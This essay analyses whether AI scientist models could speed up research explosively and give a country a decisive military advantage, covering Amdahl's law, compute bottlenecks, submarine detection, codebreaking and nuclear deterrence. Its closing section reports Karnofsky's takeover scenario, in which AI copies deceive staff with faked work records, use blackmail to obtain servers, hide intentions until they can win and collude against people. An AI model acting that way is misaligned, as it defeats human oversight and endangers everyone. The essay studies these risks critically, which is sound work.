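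Progress could also be very fast for a while even if it later fizzled out. Eth and Davidson guessed that full automation would immediately shorten the doubling time of AI software from about six months to a month or two. If it fell to one month and *r* was only 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, but software would still become about 30 times better in a little under a year. In the first year, the size of the initial speed-up may therefore matter as much as whether progress keeps accelerating.

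### The last one per cent

Most of these calculations assume that AI can do all the work. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky called this assumption the weakest part of his own case. AI might automate 99% of what science needs, but the last 1% might still hold up progress. It might be able to propose experiments but not run them, or run them but not get a regulator's approval. He added that people might not trust AI with some tasks it could do.

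A formula that computer scientists call Amdahl's law shows how much this could matter. Let *f* be the share of a project's time that goes on work AI can speed up, and let *s* be how many times faster AI does that work. If the steps have to happen one after another, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

| Share that AI speeds up (*f*) | AI is 10 times faster | AI is 100 times faster | AI is almost instant |
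|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If AI does half the work on a project instantly, the project still takes half as long as before. If AI does 99% of the work, the project can go at most 100 times faster, and that limit disappears only when AI does all of it. Going from 98% to 99% doubles the maximum speedup from 50 times to 100, while going from 1% to 2% makes almost no difference.

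The formula is useful for testing forecasts. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, quoted Amodei's prediction that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. That tenfold speed-up would be possible only if the work AI doesn't speed up takes at most a tenth of the time that biology research takes now.

The tasks AI can't yet do may be labour that people can move to. Eth and Davidson noted that once AI did 95% of the tasks in AI research, human researchers would move to the last 5% and put 20 times as much effort into them, which gives a limit of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. But if the remaining task is waiting for a cell culture to grow, adding people won't speed it up.

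The limit is also higher if a laboratory can partly make up for a scarce kind of work with more of another. A few more simulations, for instance, might replace some human judgement about which experiment to run. Tadepalli's model has a number for this, σ, which is 0 if tasks can't replace one another at all. With unlimited AI labour, the most that research effort can grow is

(1 − *f*)^(−1/(1−σ)),

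where *f* is now the share of tasks that AI can do. When σ is 0, this is the same as Amdahl's limit. Tadepalli used 0.61 in his calibration, which raises the limit from 2 to about 6 when AI can do half the tasks, from 10 to about 370 when it can do 90%, and from 100 to about 130,000 when it can do 99%. No company could supply enough AI labour to get close to the last figure, but the comparison shows how much the 99% objection depends on tasks being impossible to replace.

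It also explains how Tadepalli's model can produce an explosion without full automation. AI never does everything, but the share of work that only people can do keeps shrinking, which keeps raising the limit. People never hold back progress for long if that share shrinks fast enough, but they eventually do if it gets stuck at 1%.

The share may be shrinking quickly in AI research. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI did 1% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. If AI had helped with nothing else, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to 1.35 times. AI also helped with much of the rest, so the true limit is higher. AI's share can't grow by the same factor in another five months, because it would exceed 100%, and the remaining tasks are presumably the hardest to automate.

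### What might stay slow

Computing power is the most likely bottleneck in AI research, because researchers test ideas by training and running models. Running a million copies of the model on the company's training chips would leave no chips for experiments. Suppose the company instead runs 500,000 copies on half the chips and uses the other half for experiments. If 2,000 human researchers had previously shared that experimental half, each copy would have 1/250 as much computing power for experiments as each researcher had.

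The copies might choose their experiments so well that limited computing power hardly matters. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out what follows if it does matter. If more thinking can't readily replace computing power, then on a fixed number of chips even unlimited thinking produces only a limited amount of research effort. The growth equation then loses its accelerating term, and an explosion requires φ alone to be greater than 1. But if φ were greater than 1, a constant number of human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI, and studies of past progress in software find no sign that φ is so high.

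The evidence about which case applies is poor. Cunningham and colleagues called Whitfill and Wu's attempt to measure it inconclusive. According to Chan and colleagues, the answer depends on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. If they must, more efficient software doesn't solve the problem, because it reduces the compute each experiment needs but also lets the company train a larger model, which needs larger experiments.

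Eth and Davidson argued that small experiments may be enough. They pointed out that OpenAI had accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. AI systems doing research could also catch mistakes before running an experiment, stop it as soon as the answer was clear, and analyse the results in far more depth than people have time for. But Cunningham and colleagues noted that many past improvements in AI software worked much better in large models than in small ones. In an extreme case, a company could get no benefit from its new ideas until it had more chips.

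Training also takes time. A leading model can take three months or more, so a company with thousands of improvements ready might still have to wait for the next version. Eth and Davidson thought this would delay an explosion but not prevent one. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, the company could use some of the gain to finish in a third of the time and the rest to train with ten times as much effective computation. It could also improve a model it had already trained.

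Outside computing, researchers often have to wait much longer for experiments, which limits how soon results arrive more strictly than how many arrive. Suppose that a new drug takes ten years to develop, including six years of clinical trials that AI can't shorten. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the drug would still take six years, so development would be only about 1.7 times faster. But an AI that designed a hundred good candidates at once could fill a hundred trials, and its candidates might fail less often. After the first six years, patients might get far more new drugs each year, provided that there were enough hospitals, volunteers and money for the trials.

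Governments and the public can also slow research. Drug regulators are the obvious example, but politics also affects the supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cited reporting in The Economist that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Governments can change rules, unlike the laws of chemistry, and might do so quickly if they feared falling behind a rival.

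Judgement is the hardest bottleneck to assess. Agrawal and colleagues divided research into choosing questions, generating ideas, designing experiments and testing. A bottleneck at any of these stages can lower the productivity of the whole process. They argued that AI is good at searching huge numbers of possibilities when it has plenty of data, and that people will keep an advantage where data are scarce and someone has to decide what matters.

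Agrawal and colleagues' equation multiplies the productivity of the four stages of research together, so an AI that made the design of experiments a hundred times more productive would make science as a whole a hundred times more productive, even if it did nothing for the other three stages. Under Amdahl's law, if the four stages took equal time, the same improvement would make a project only about 1.3 times faster. Agrawal and colleagues didn't defend their choice to multiply the stages, and it is clearly too generous for work that has to happen in order.

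They also assumed that AI would struggle with judgement for about ten years, though they didn't rule out AI acquiring it eventually. Fourteen months later, that assumption already looks doubtful for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues reported a test by Anthropic in which its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from the year before. Those decisions were within projects that people had set up, and people still appear to do most of the high-level planning, based on OpenAI's figures from September. Choosing the next step well is some evidence that a model can also choose which problem to work on, but that ability is much harder to test.

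### Whether a few industries would be enough

Karnofsky accepted most of the objection, agreeing that the consequences he had described would require extreme levels of automation and that he hadn't shown how to achieve them. But he replied that the automation needn't extend to the whole economy. It might be enough for AI to develop ever better computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes that could build more computers in space, where energy and metal are abundant. The robots would build the panels, the panels would power the computers, and the computers would run the AI that designed better robots. Energy, materials and computing power could then grow explosively even if medicine and education hardly changed.

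This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that clinical trials or school boards would hold back everything, but a weaker reply to the 99% objection, because Amdahl's law also applies within each industry. A chip factory depends on hundreds of suppliers, and if one of them can't expand, it delays the factory. Solar farms and mines need land and permits. Karnofsky replaced the problem of automating almost everything with the easier one of automating a few industries completely, but he didn't show that these industries lack a last 1% that is hard to automate.

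AI research is a better candidate for full automation than any of them. Chan and colleagues noted that it takes place mostly on computers and has many clear measures of success, and that AI companies have unrivalled data about how they do it. But an explosion there could be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguished the narrow abilities that improve AI software from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and thought the narrow ones were more likely to accelerate soon.

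Even inside AI research, the gains might be temporary. Suppose two processes each account for half of a model's computing costs, and AI can make only one of them cheaper. The total then can't fall by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues called this a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a time and then stalls because of the parts AI hasn't learned to improve.

A scientist model would have an advantage here over an AI that did only AI research. It could work on chip design when computing power became the limit, and on robots and cheaper experiments when laboratory work did. Chan and colleagues cited a theoretical study by Davidson, Anton Korinek and others, which found that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could produce an explosion even if some tasks resisted automation. The company could also spend its revenue on more chips. But these feedback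 loops depend on factories, power stations and construction sites, so each cycle would take years, while a software cycle might take weeks.

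## From faster research to military advantage

The boldest claim is that if a scientist model gets past enough of these bottlenecks to make research much faster, the first country to have it would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Such an advantage is a lead large enough for one country to prevail over all its rivals combined.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the term well known in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He listed several "superpowers" a machine might have, each an ability to do some kind of task far better than anyone else. One was technology research, which he thought could give whoever had it a powerful military force. Enough copies of a scientist model would come close to having this superpower.

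Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to the United States and China in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that a country behind in stealth or hypersonic missiles can make up for it with strengths elsewhere, but that billions of automated scientists would put their owner ahead in every technology at once. *AI and International Security* (2026), an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, offers some support for this. It observes that leading models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding, writing and other tasks at about the same time, so the first group to reach one important level of ability may be the first to reach many.

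The argument that faster research lets the leader prevail over its rivals depends on three steps. The research must give the leader weapons or defences that its rivals lack, the leader must build and field them in time to use them, and the rivals must be unable to copy them, counter them or strike first. If any step fails, the leader may still have a useful advantage, but not a decisive one.

### A century of undersea research in ten years

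A country that keeps all its nuclear weapons on land has to worry that a surprise attack will destroy them. Ballistic missile submarines remove most of this worry, because an attacker who can't find them must expect retaliation. Britain keeps its entire nuclear force on four submarines, with at least one always on patrol. The United States, France and Russia also depend heavily on theirs.

Pruet and colleagues imagined that from 2030 AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. If *a* is the speed-up, then in year *t* the field has reached the level that people would otherwise have expected in the year

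2030 + *a* × (*t* − 2030).

If *a* is 10, sensors in 2040 would be as advanced as those otherwise expected in 2130. The United States plans to use its new Columbia-class submarines until roughly 2080, but sensors would reach the level expected for that year by 2035. The Navy expects to finish the first boat in 2031, according to *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025). That boat would therefore have about four years at sea before it faced the sensors otherwise expected at its planned retirement.

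A smaller speed-up would also cause trouble. If research went three times as fast, the sensors of 2080 would arrive in about 2047, and if it went twice as fast, in 2055. Either way, the submarines would still have decades of planned service left.

One line of research uses magnetism. A steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and superconducting sensors can measure very small distortions. However, these sensors need extreme cooling, which is awkward at sea. AI might help chemists find superconductors that work at higher temperatures, although Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough.

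Even a breakthrough in sensitivity would leave navies needing a very large number of sensors. The distortion weakens with roughly the cube of distance, so a sensor a thousand times as sensitive would have only ten times the range and cover a hundred times the area. If the range today is about a kilometre, the improved sensor would reach ten kilometres and cover some 300 square kilometres of sea. The North Atlantic is about 40 million square kilometres, so monitoring all of it at once would take more than 100,000 sensors. Mounting them on moving drones would reduce the number, but the sea's magnetic noise would increase it.

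The tenfold speed-up is also a demanding assumption. By Amdahl's law, it would require that sea trials and other work that AI can't speed up make up no more than a tenth of current research time. Pruet and colleagues chose the figure as an illustration and wrote that nobody could yet make a sound quantitative forecast of how much AI would speed up science.

Generous and colleagues, who work at Los Alamos National Laboratory and share an author with the OpenAI paper, pointed to results that AI had already produced ahead of time. Researchers had been finding about 2,500 new stable inorganic compounds a year. AI then added nearly 400,000, which would have taken 160 years at the old rate. New compounds matter for armour, stealth coatings and hypersonic missiles, but the comparison overstates AI's contribution because most of these were computer predictions. Making a predicted compound can be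 difficult, and so can confirming that you have made it, as the A-Lab's misread X-ray patterns showed.

### Hacking and codebreaking

AI is more likely to speed up research dramatically where a computer can check the answer. Codebreaking is an obvious case, and Generous and colleagues described an approach to it that resembles strip-mining.

Employing six mathematicians at $20,000 a month each costs $1.44 million a year. Generous and colleagues supposed that a very efficient team might produce one promising idea for factoring large numbers in that time. They estimated that AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. If a thousand ideas cost $300, each costs 30 cents, and the AI is the better buy as long as its ideas are more than about one five-millionth as likely to work as the team's. The calculation assumes that the ideas differ enough to be worth testing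 separately, since a million variations on the same mistake would be worth nothing.

The clearest military warning so far has come from hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. According to the Atlantic Council's *Mythos, not the Iran war, is the most significant geopolitical warning*, the model could reportedly find and exploit thousands of unknown flaws in software that banks, communications networks and infrastructure rely on. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that the model was a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

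An attacker with such a model threatens organisations that run ordinary software and patch it slowly, which must include many military offices. Nuclear forces are harder to reach because governments keep much of their command equipment off outside networks. This isolation is imperfect, as the malicious program Stuxnet showed when it damaged centrifuges at an Iranian plant that had no internet connection. But its makers needed years of preparation and a way to carry it inside, and the damage was limited to part of one programme.

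The cryptographic results of 2026 are less threatening than their headlines might suggest. An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can recover the primes can work out the private key. In November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in RSA with 1024-bit keys. One allows older protections on digital signatures to be bypassed, and the other concerns factoring such keys in bulk.

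A faster attack on 1024-bit keys threatens old equipment, and perhaps secrets that someone recorded years ago but couldn't read at the time. It doesn't automatically threaten keys of 2048 bits, the minimum length cryptographers have long recommended. The usual estimates are about 2⁸⁰ steps to break a 1024-bit key and about 2¹¹² to break a 2048-bit key, which is more than four billion times as many.

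Cryptographers designed post-quantum encryption to withstand quantum computers. The main standards rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, rather than on factoring. Pruet and colleagues listed a break in post-quantum encryption among the advances that could upset deterrence, since governments might no longer trust their own warnings and orders. The damage would depend on what broke. In 2022 two mathematicians broke SIKE, a candidate post-quantum system, in about an hour on an ordinary computer, but the lattice systems survived because they use different mathematics. A general method for solving lattice problems would be far worse, because it would threaten the systems governments are now moving to.

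In November 2025, Generous and colleagues wrote that they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They added that this was little comfort, since a country that had made one would try to keep it secret. The public results of 2026 show AI speeding up some research with military uses, most clearly in hacking, but they include nothing comparable to a way of detecting submarines throughout the oceans.

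### Wonder weapons

Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation, told a Senate subcommittee that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon". In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), he gave the example of a "splendid first cyber strike", an attack on an enemy's computers so complete that the enemy could not retaliate in kind. He asked what the US government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers as capable as the top 1% of human programmers.

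In the paper behind the testimony, Mitre and Joel Predd found no clear technical path to a wonder weapon. An article in Lawfare called the notion "dangerous and misguided" and attributed it to comparisons with the Manhattan Project. According to the article, AGI would probably be more like a general-purpose technology, valuable in many areas.

The comparison with the atomic bomb is misleading in one respect. By the spring of 1940, physicists in Britain had calculated that a few kilograms of uranium-235 might be enough for a bomb, and the Manhattan Project was largely an enormous effort to obtain the material. Nobody has made an equivalent calculation for a weapon that AI is supposed to invent.

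But the lack of a known path is weaker evidence than it looks, because the purpose of a scientist model would be to find paths that people have missed. Pruet and colleagues noted that quantum algorithms for codebreaking, the gene-editing method CRISPR and generative AI all came as surprises. RAND's finding is a good reason not to build a defence policy around a particular wonder weapon, but a much weaker reason to think that none is possible.

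Of the weapons that faster research might produce, a cyber weapon is the most plausible because its owner can copy it without a factory. However, Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, pointed out that no cyberattack has ever disabled a whole society, even though Russia has had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine. Better AI could change this, but the targets would also have used AI to find and fix their flaws.

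### From a design to a fighting force

Most weapons need more than code. Turning a discovery into something soldiers can use involves money, factories, training and new ways of fighting.

Aschenbrenner's preferred example was the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition defeated it in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner put the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years, in sensors, guided bombs, stealth and tank sights. He argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could produce the same imbalance, because AI might compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

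The Gulf War is good evidence that a technological lead of a few decades can decide a battle. But the coalition's lead was in equipment it had already bought in quantity and learned to use. The Abrams tank had entered service in 1980, and the F-117 stealth aircraft had first flown in 1981. Designs for these weapons would not have stopped Iraqi tanks if the Americans had not yet built them. The example is also limited because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and its defeat left Saddam Hussein in power for another twelve years.

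Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, has argued for years that assimilating new technology matters more than inventing it. In an interview with Pruet and colleagues, he compared AI in the armed forces to a feast set before someone whose jaw is wired shut. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, recorded in July 2025, he said that the Pentagon already knew AI was important and needed to act. He thought talk of a coming AGI gave officials an excuse to wait, as though its arrival would make everything else irrelevant. He called AI "spiky", meaning that it becomes very good at some things well before others, and wanted the armed forces to practise with what already existed.

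The political scientist James Fearon gave a more general reason for delay in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Even if AI works out how to make swarms of drones fight brilliantly, someone still has to set up the factories and settle thousands of details, and a military then has to make thousands more decisions about how to use the drones. The people involved have conflicting interests and keep information to themselves, and more intelligence doesn't remove those conflicts.

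The timetables for existing weapons support this. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should take eleven years. Even a modest change to a nuclear warhead typically takes about ten years, according to Generous and colleagues.

Aschenbrenner expected automation to overcome much of this delay, with robot factories producing billions of drones and millions of missile interceptors. That could shorten the time from research to military advantage, but he allowed up to a decade for the leader's economy to pull far ahead. His objection to relying on today's procurement times is strongest for small, cheap weapons. The time needed to build a submarine fleet is a poor guide to the time needed for drones, and Ukraine has shown that a country at war can put new ones into use in months.

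### How long a rival stays behind

In 2026 American companies have the best models, but Chinese models are close behind. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece, puts the gap at two to three months and says people once assumed it was more than a year. Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, a Russian-language account of an article in Foreign Policy, cites a similar Epoch AI estimate of a few months and names Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 Max and GLM-5.3 as the leading Chinese models. These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, so unreleased systems could make the true gap larger or smaller.

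It is tempting to conclude that a lead of months is worthless when weapons take years to field. The arithmetic is a little different. Let *L* be the time by which a rival makes a discovery later than the leader, *D* the time the leader takes to field it, and *R* the time the rival takes. The leader then has the weapon to itself for

*L* + *R* − *D*.

If both sides take equally long to field a new capability, the leader keeps its original lead. If one side is slower, the difference can easily exceed a lead of a few months.

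| Case | Rival's lag in discovery | Leader's fielding time | Rival's fielding time | Leader's time alone with the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both build slowly | 3 months | 10 years | 10 years | 3 months |
| Leader builds faster | 3 months | 5 years | 10 years | 5 years 3 months |
| Rival builds faster | 3 months | 10 years | 8 years | None: the rival is first by 21 months |
| A cyber weapon | 3 months | 1 week | 1 week | 3 months |

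Mitre made the same point from the history of military innovation, where adopting a technology has mattered more than being first to the breakthrough. For submarines and missile defences, a country would gain more from halving its building time than from adding three months to its lead in AI. With cyber weapons, however, both sides can use a new attack almost at once, so nearly all of the leader's advantage comes from finding it first.

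Faster research makes each month of lead worth more. If research moves ten times as fast, a two-year lead amounts to 20 years of progress at the old pace, which is about the size of the technology gap between the two sides in the Gulf War. This is roughly Aschenbrenner's calculation, and it is sound, but it depends on a two-year lead. A three-month lead would amount to only two and a half years of progress at the old pace. To turn three months into 25 years, research would have to go a hundred times as fast. Aschenbrenner did think that a lead of months might be decisive in a very rapid intelligence explosion. In anything slower, his argument holds only if the leader is much further ahead than American companies now appear to be.

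The lead could shrink further if rivals copy the model. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, which transfers some of the ability without access to the weights. This takes many answers and usually produces an imperfect copy. A rival that stole the weights would have the same model. Aschenbrenner himself thought in 2024 that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal the key methods or the finished weights, and that a stolen automated researcher would let China start its own intelligence explosion.

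Diffusion can also happen through ordinary sales. The Atlantic Council quoted a senior American official as saying that OpenAI and Google were not far behind Mythos. On 9 June, about two months after restricting Mythos, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

Even if two countries have similar models, one with ten times as many chips can run far more copies. Pruet and colleagues left open whether this would produce discoveries decisively faster. If testing an idea takes few resources, extra chips might produce many more discoveries, or they might mostly produce the same ones sooner. American export controls on chips may therefore preserve an advantage that a comparison of the best models doesn't show.

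### The American nuclear monopoly

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb is the one modern case of a country having the most powerful weapon in the world to itself. It lasted about four years, from the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 to the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949.

Secrecy at Los Alamos protected the atomic bomb's design less well than its planners had hoped. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how the laboratory kept its scientists behind fences, gave them cover stories and monitored their communications. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, still passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. The Soviet Union tested it in 1949, but the CIA had estimated a year earlier that 1953 was the most likely date.

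The nuclear monopoly was a very large advantage, but the United States didn't prevail over the Soviet Union with it. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and in June Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin. President Truman responded with an airlift. The United States then had only about 50 atomic bombs, and the Soviet army was strong enough to threaten western Europe even if Soviet cities were destroyed.

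The American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 doesn't prove that a monopoly can never be decisive. American leaders held back partly because they were unwilling to use the bomb, and a less scrupulous government might have issued threats. With faster factories, the United States could have had hundreds of bombs before 1949. Still, the case counts against the view that a lead of a few months would settle everything. The United States had four years, a weapon with no effective defence and a rival with nothing comparable, yet the balance that followed lasted for decades. A country with a scientist model today would face rivals that already had nuclear weapons.

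Weisiger thought that even a reliable nuclear monopoly might not help its owner win everyday disputes. Nuclear powers have often struggled in wars against countries without nuclear weapons. The United States could not impose the governments it wanted in Iraq and Afghanistan, despite having far more military power than its opponents there.

### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

To prevail over Russia or China, the leader would have to destroy their nuclear weapons before they could use them, or stop nearly all of those they launched. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence would make both possible. He expected better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones to sabotage nuclear forces from within, and factories to produce thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

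Fearon thought this very unlikely. A disarming strike must succeed against submarines, trucks, aircraft and buried stores at almost the same moment, and nobody can rehearse it on the real targets. If there are 100 targets, and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%. At 99.9% each, it is still about 90%, which leaves the attacker a one in ten risk of losing a city or worse. Without a test, the attacker also can't rule out that its true chance per target is 95%, in which case the strike would almost certainly fail.

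The failures might not be independent, because an attack that disabled the enemy's whole command system would stop every weapon at once. This is why cyber weapons worry people more than better missiles do. Fearon replied that such damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. The defender could also isolate its systems more strictly and use printed tables of random codes.

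Defenders have many other options, such as adding decoys, keeping bombers in the air, and choosing routes at random so that an AI has no pattern to discover. If the oceans became transparent, Fearon noted, Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal, China in Qinghai Lake and the United States in Lake Superior, out of reach of an enemy's submarine hunters. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop a bomb smuggled in by boat. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defence.

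Arguments like this can go on indefinitely, as one side imagines a new ability and the other imagines a defence. Fearon compared it to Calvinball, the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. He argued that if AI may do anything that physics allows, no policy can be tested against it. That objection is fair, but his own case also relies partly on imagination. He wrote that he couldn't see how AI would guarantee success against smuggled weapons, which reflects a limit on what he could imagine. His arguments from randomness and the impossibility of testing are stronger, because they would hold even for a very intelligent attacker.

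Timing is the weakest part of Fearon's case. Decoys and airborne bombers can be ready quickly, but new submarines can't, so a country might be vulnerable for some years while it waits for them. Generous and colleagues, who were much more alarmed about AI than Fearon was, doubted that the United States could modify its present systems, including its submarines, fast enough. They proposed preparing many different ways of striking back, including some that the country had developed but never deployed. They thought constant innovation could probably always preserve the ability to retaliate, but at the risk of a destabilising arms race.

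Even without an attack on nuclear forces, AI could make a large difference on the battlefield. Weisiger granted that it would think better and faster than human commanders but doubted that either advantage would bring easy victories. AI could find the best available gamble, but that gamble would still be risky. If a defender chooses between two equally good positions by tossing a coin, even the best attacker will guess wrong half the time. The German conquest of France in 1940 depended on a clever deception, but it was also a gamble, because quicker French and British generals might have cut off the attacking army.

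Pruet and colleagues described an exception to this, which they called a trap. Suppose a move looks attractive for eleven decisions and proves disastrous at the twelfth. A commander who can plan only ten decisions ahead will fall into the trap, while one who can plan twelve can set it on purpose. A small improvement in planning could then make a sudden difference. But the trap would have to be one that the enemy couldn't avoid by being unpredictable, and commanders in a real war have much poorer information than players of a board game.

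Speed has similar limits. When drones became important in Ukraine, each side responded with jammers, nets and drones of its own. Weisiger expected AI to prompt similar countermeasures. Each side would focus its attacks on any system that gave the other an edge, so the leader would have to keep replacing its losses, and its factories' capacity would limit how long it could stay ahead. Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, advised the American armed forces to use AI in ways that favour large numbers, deception, resilience to hacking and more freedom for local commanders. Forces organised like this would also be harder for an enemy's AI to defeat.

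### A large lead that doesn't last

An advantage can be very large without being decisive. A country might be able to read its rivals' messages for six months, or have unstoppable drones for five years. It could win a war against a weaker neighbour in that time. But it would have a decisive strategic advantage only if it could use the lead to prevail over its strongest rivals combined before they caught up.

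The evidence favours a large but temporary military advantage. AI is clearly speeding up some research that matters to armed forces, so the first step of Aschenbrenner's argument is plausible. But turning research into weapons is slow for most physical weapons. American and Chinese models are months apart, and nuclear deterrence gives the side that is behind a way to avoid conquest even if it loses in everything else. Against states without nuclear weapons or a powerful ally, the leader could come much closer to dominance. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security* reports that Matan Chorev of RAND expects the gap between the great powers and emerging powers to grow, but also thinks America and China will find it harder than they hoped to turn AI into geopolitical dominance.

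A temporary lead can sometimes become permanent. Danzig called the advantage of moving first in cyberspace "significant but perishable", but noted that a country could use it to repair its own systems and hide means of attack in its opponent's. The hidden means of attack would remain useful after the opponent had an equally good AI, at least until someone found them.

A country could also gain an advantage through economic growth. Think Tank Weekly's *Decisive Economic Advantage* summarises a RAND model in which a country with AGI earns more, invests the proceeds in better technology and moves further ahead. In some simulations this creates lasting dominance even without recursive self-improvement, and the longer other countries wait to respond, the less they can do. The model concerns economic power, which doesn't translate directly into conquest. North Korea has a tiny economy and about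 7% of America's population but, as Fearon pointed out, its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. A government might not need to invade anyone, though, if the rest of the world depended on its chips, medicines and machines.

Much also depends on how capable AI becomes. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* contrasts superintelligence, where even a narrow lead might be decisive, with AI whose abilities remain uneven and eventually level off, where adoption would matter more than being first. The unevenness of AI in 2026 is weak evidence about a system that doesn't exist yet. The case for a decisive advantage would become much stronger if one country were years ahead, if research were going a hundred times as fast, or if automated factories had cut the time it takes to field new weapons from years to weeks.

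*How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power*, published by RAND researchers in Foreign Affairs in December 2026, starts from the temporary lead. The researchers expected most discoveries to come from companies and universities using commercial models, and to spread rapidly to America's rivals. They saw the short period before that happens as Washington's chance to gain a lasting advantage. They wanted the government to build a "conversion machine", a set of institutions that could spot an important breakthrough, judge its security implications and put it to use before a rival did.

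One of their examples shows that defenders can have only a few days to use a discovery they made first. In October two security firms used AI to find serious flaws in PHP, the programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. Word got out before the repair was ready. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, and within five days attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, according to SC Media UK, though nobody had reported mass attacks.

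## Why the system itself might be a danger

Cotra and Karnofsky worried less about one country using a scientist model against another than about copies of the model turning on everyone, including the country that built them. They argued that the copies could overpower humanity if they tried, and that training might produce copies that would try.

### Strength in numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky defended the claim that AI systems would be able to defeat humanity. He set motive aside by asking readers to suppose that, "for some weird reason", people kept designing AIs that worked together to overthrow humanity.

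Karnofsky thought AI could be dangerous even without the machine of the familiar story, which is far cleverer than any person, hacks the world's computers and invents irresistible weapons. He assumed AIs about as capable as people who work remotely from a computer, and his argument relied on there being a large number of them.

Karnofsky supposed, using estimates from an earlier report by Cotra, that the first such system would arrive around 2036. Its developer could then run several hundred million copies for about a year on the computing power used to train it. That is more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. If the copies' earnings and discoveries led to more copies, they might number in the billions. He compared them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who were trying to bring down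 civilisation over the internet.

His figure is far higher than the million copies in the earlier example, mainly because he assumed a much larger training run. A million tireless experts would make a formidable organisation, but they wouldn't rival humanity. With fewer copies, the argument depends more on growth, because the AIs would have to gain a great deal of computing power before people became alarmed.

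The danger also depends on whether AIs would cooperate with each other against people. If many companies and governments have their own AIs, those AIs might keep each other in check. Karnofsky replied that this wouldn't help if the AIs were willing to side with each other against people. That is true, but he assumed such cooperation from the start and didn't show that it is likely. It is most plausible among copies of one scientist model, because they share weights and perhaps an underlying aim. AIs that rival companies trained separately might have no more reason to trust each other than their owners do.

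### Switching off the servers

It seems somebody could turn the copies off, because they would run on servers that people own. They would also need electricity, cooling and replacement chips, and for years to come they would need people to operate the power stations and chip factories.

Karnofsky agreed that this would make a takeover harder, but he expected a large population of AIs to find a way round it. They could get people to rent servers for them through payment, deception or blackmail. They could also stay on a company's servers and show its staff convincing records of profitable work while they did something else. Most would behave well until they had a real chance of winning, so people would keep adding copies and might put them in charge of robots and weapons. He compared this to a civil war, in which people can quickly move from peace to fighting once they see that they could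 succeed together.

From a safe base, the AIs could recruit more allies, develop weapons and build robots that they secretly controlled. Governments might hesitate to attack the base even after discovering it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

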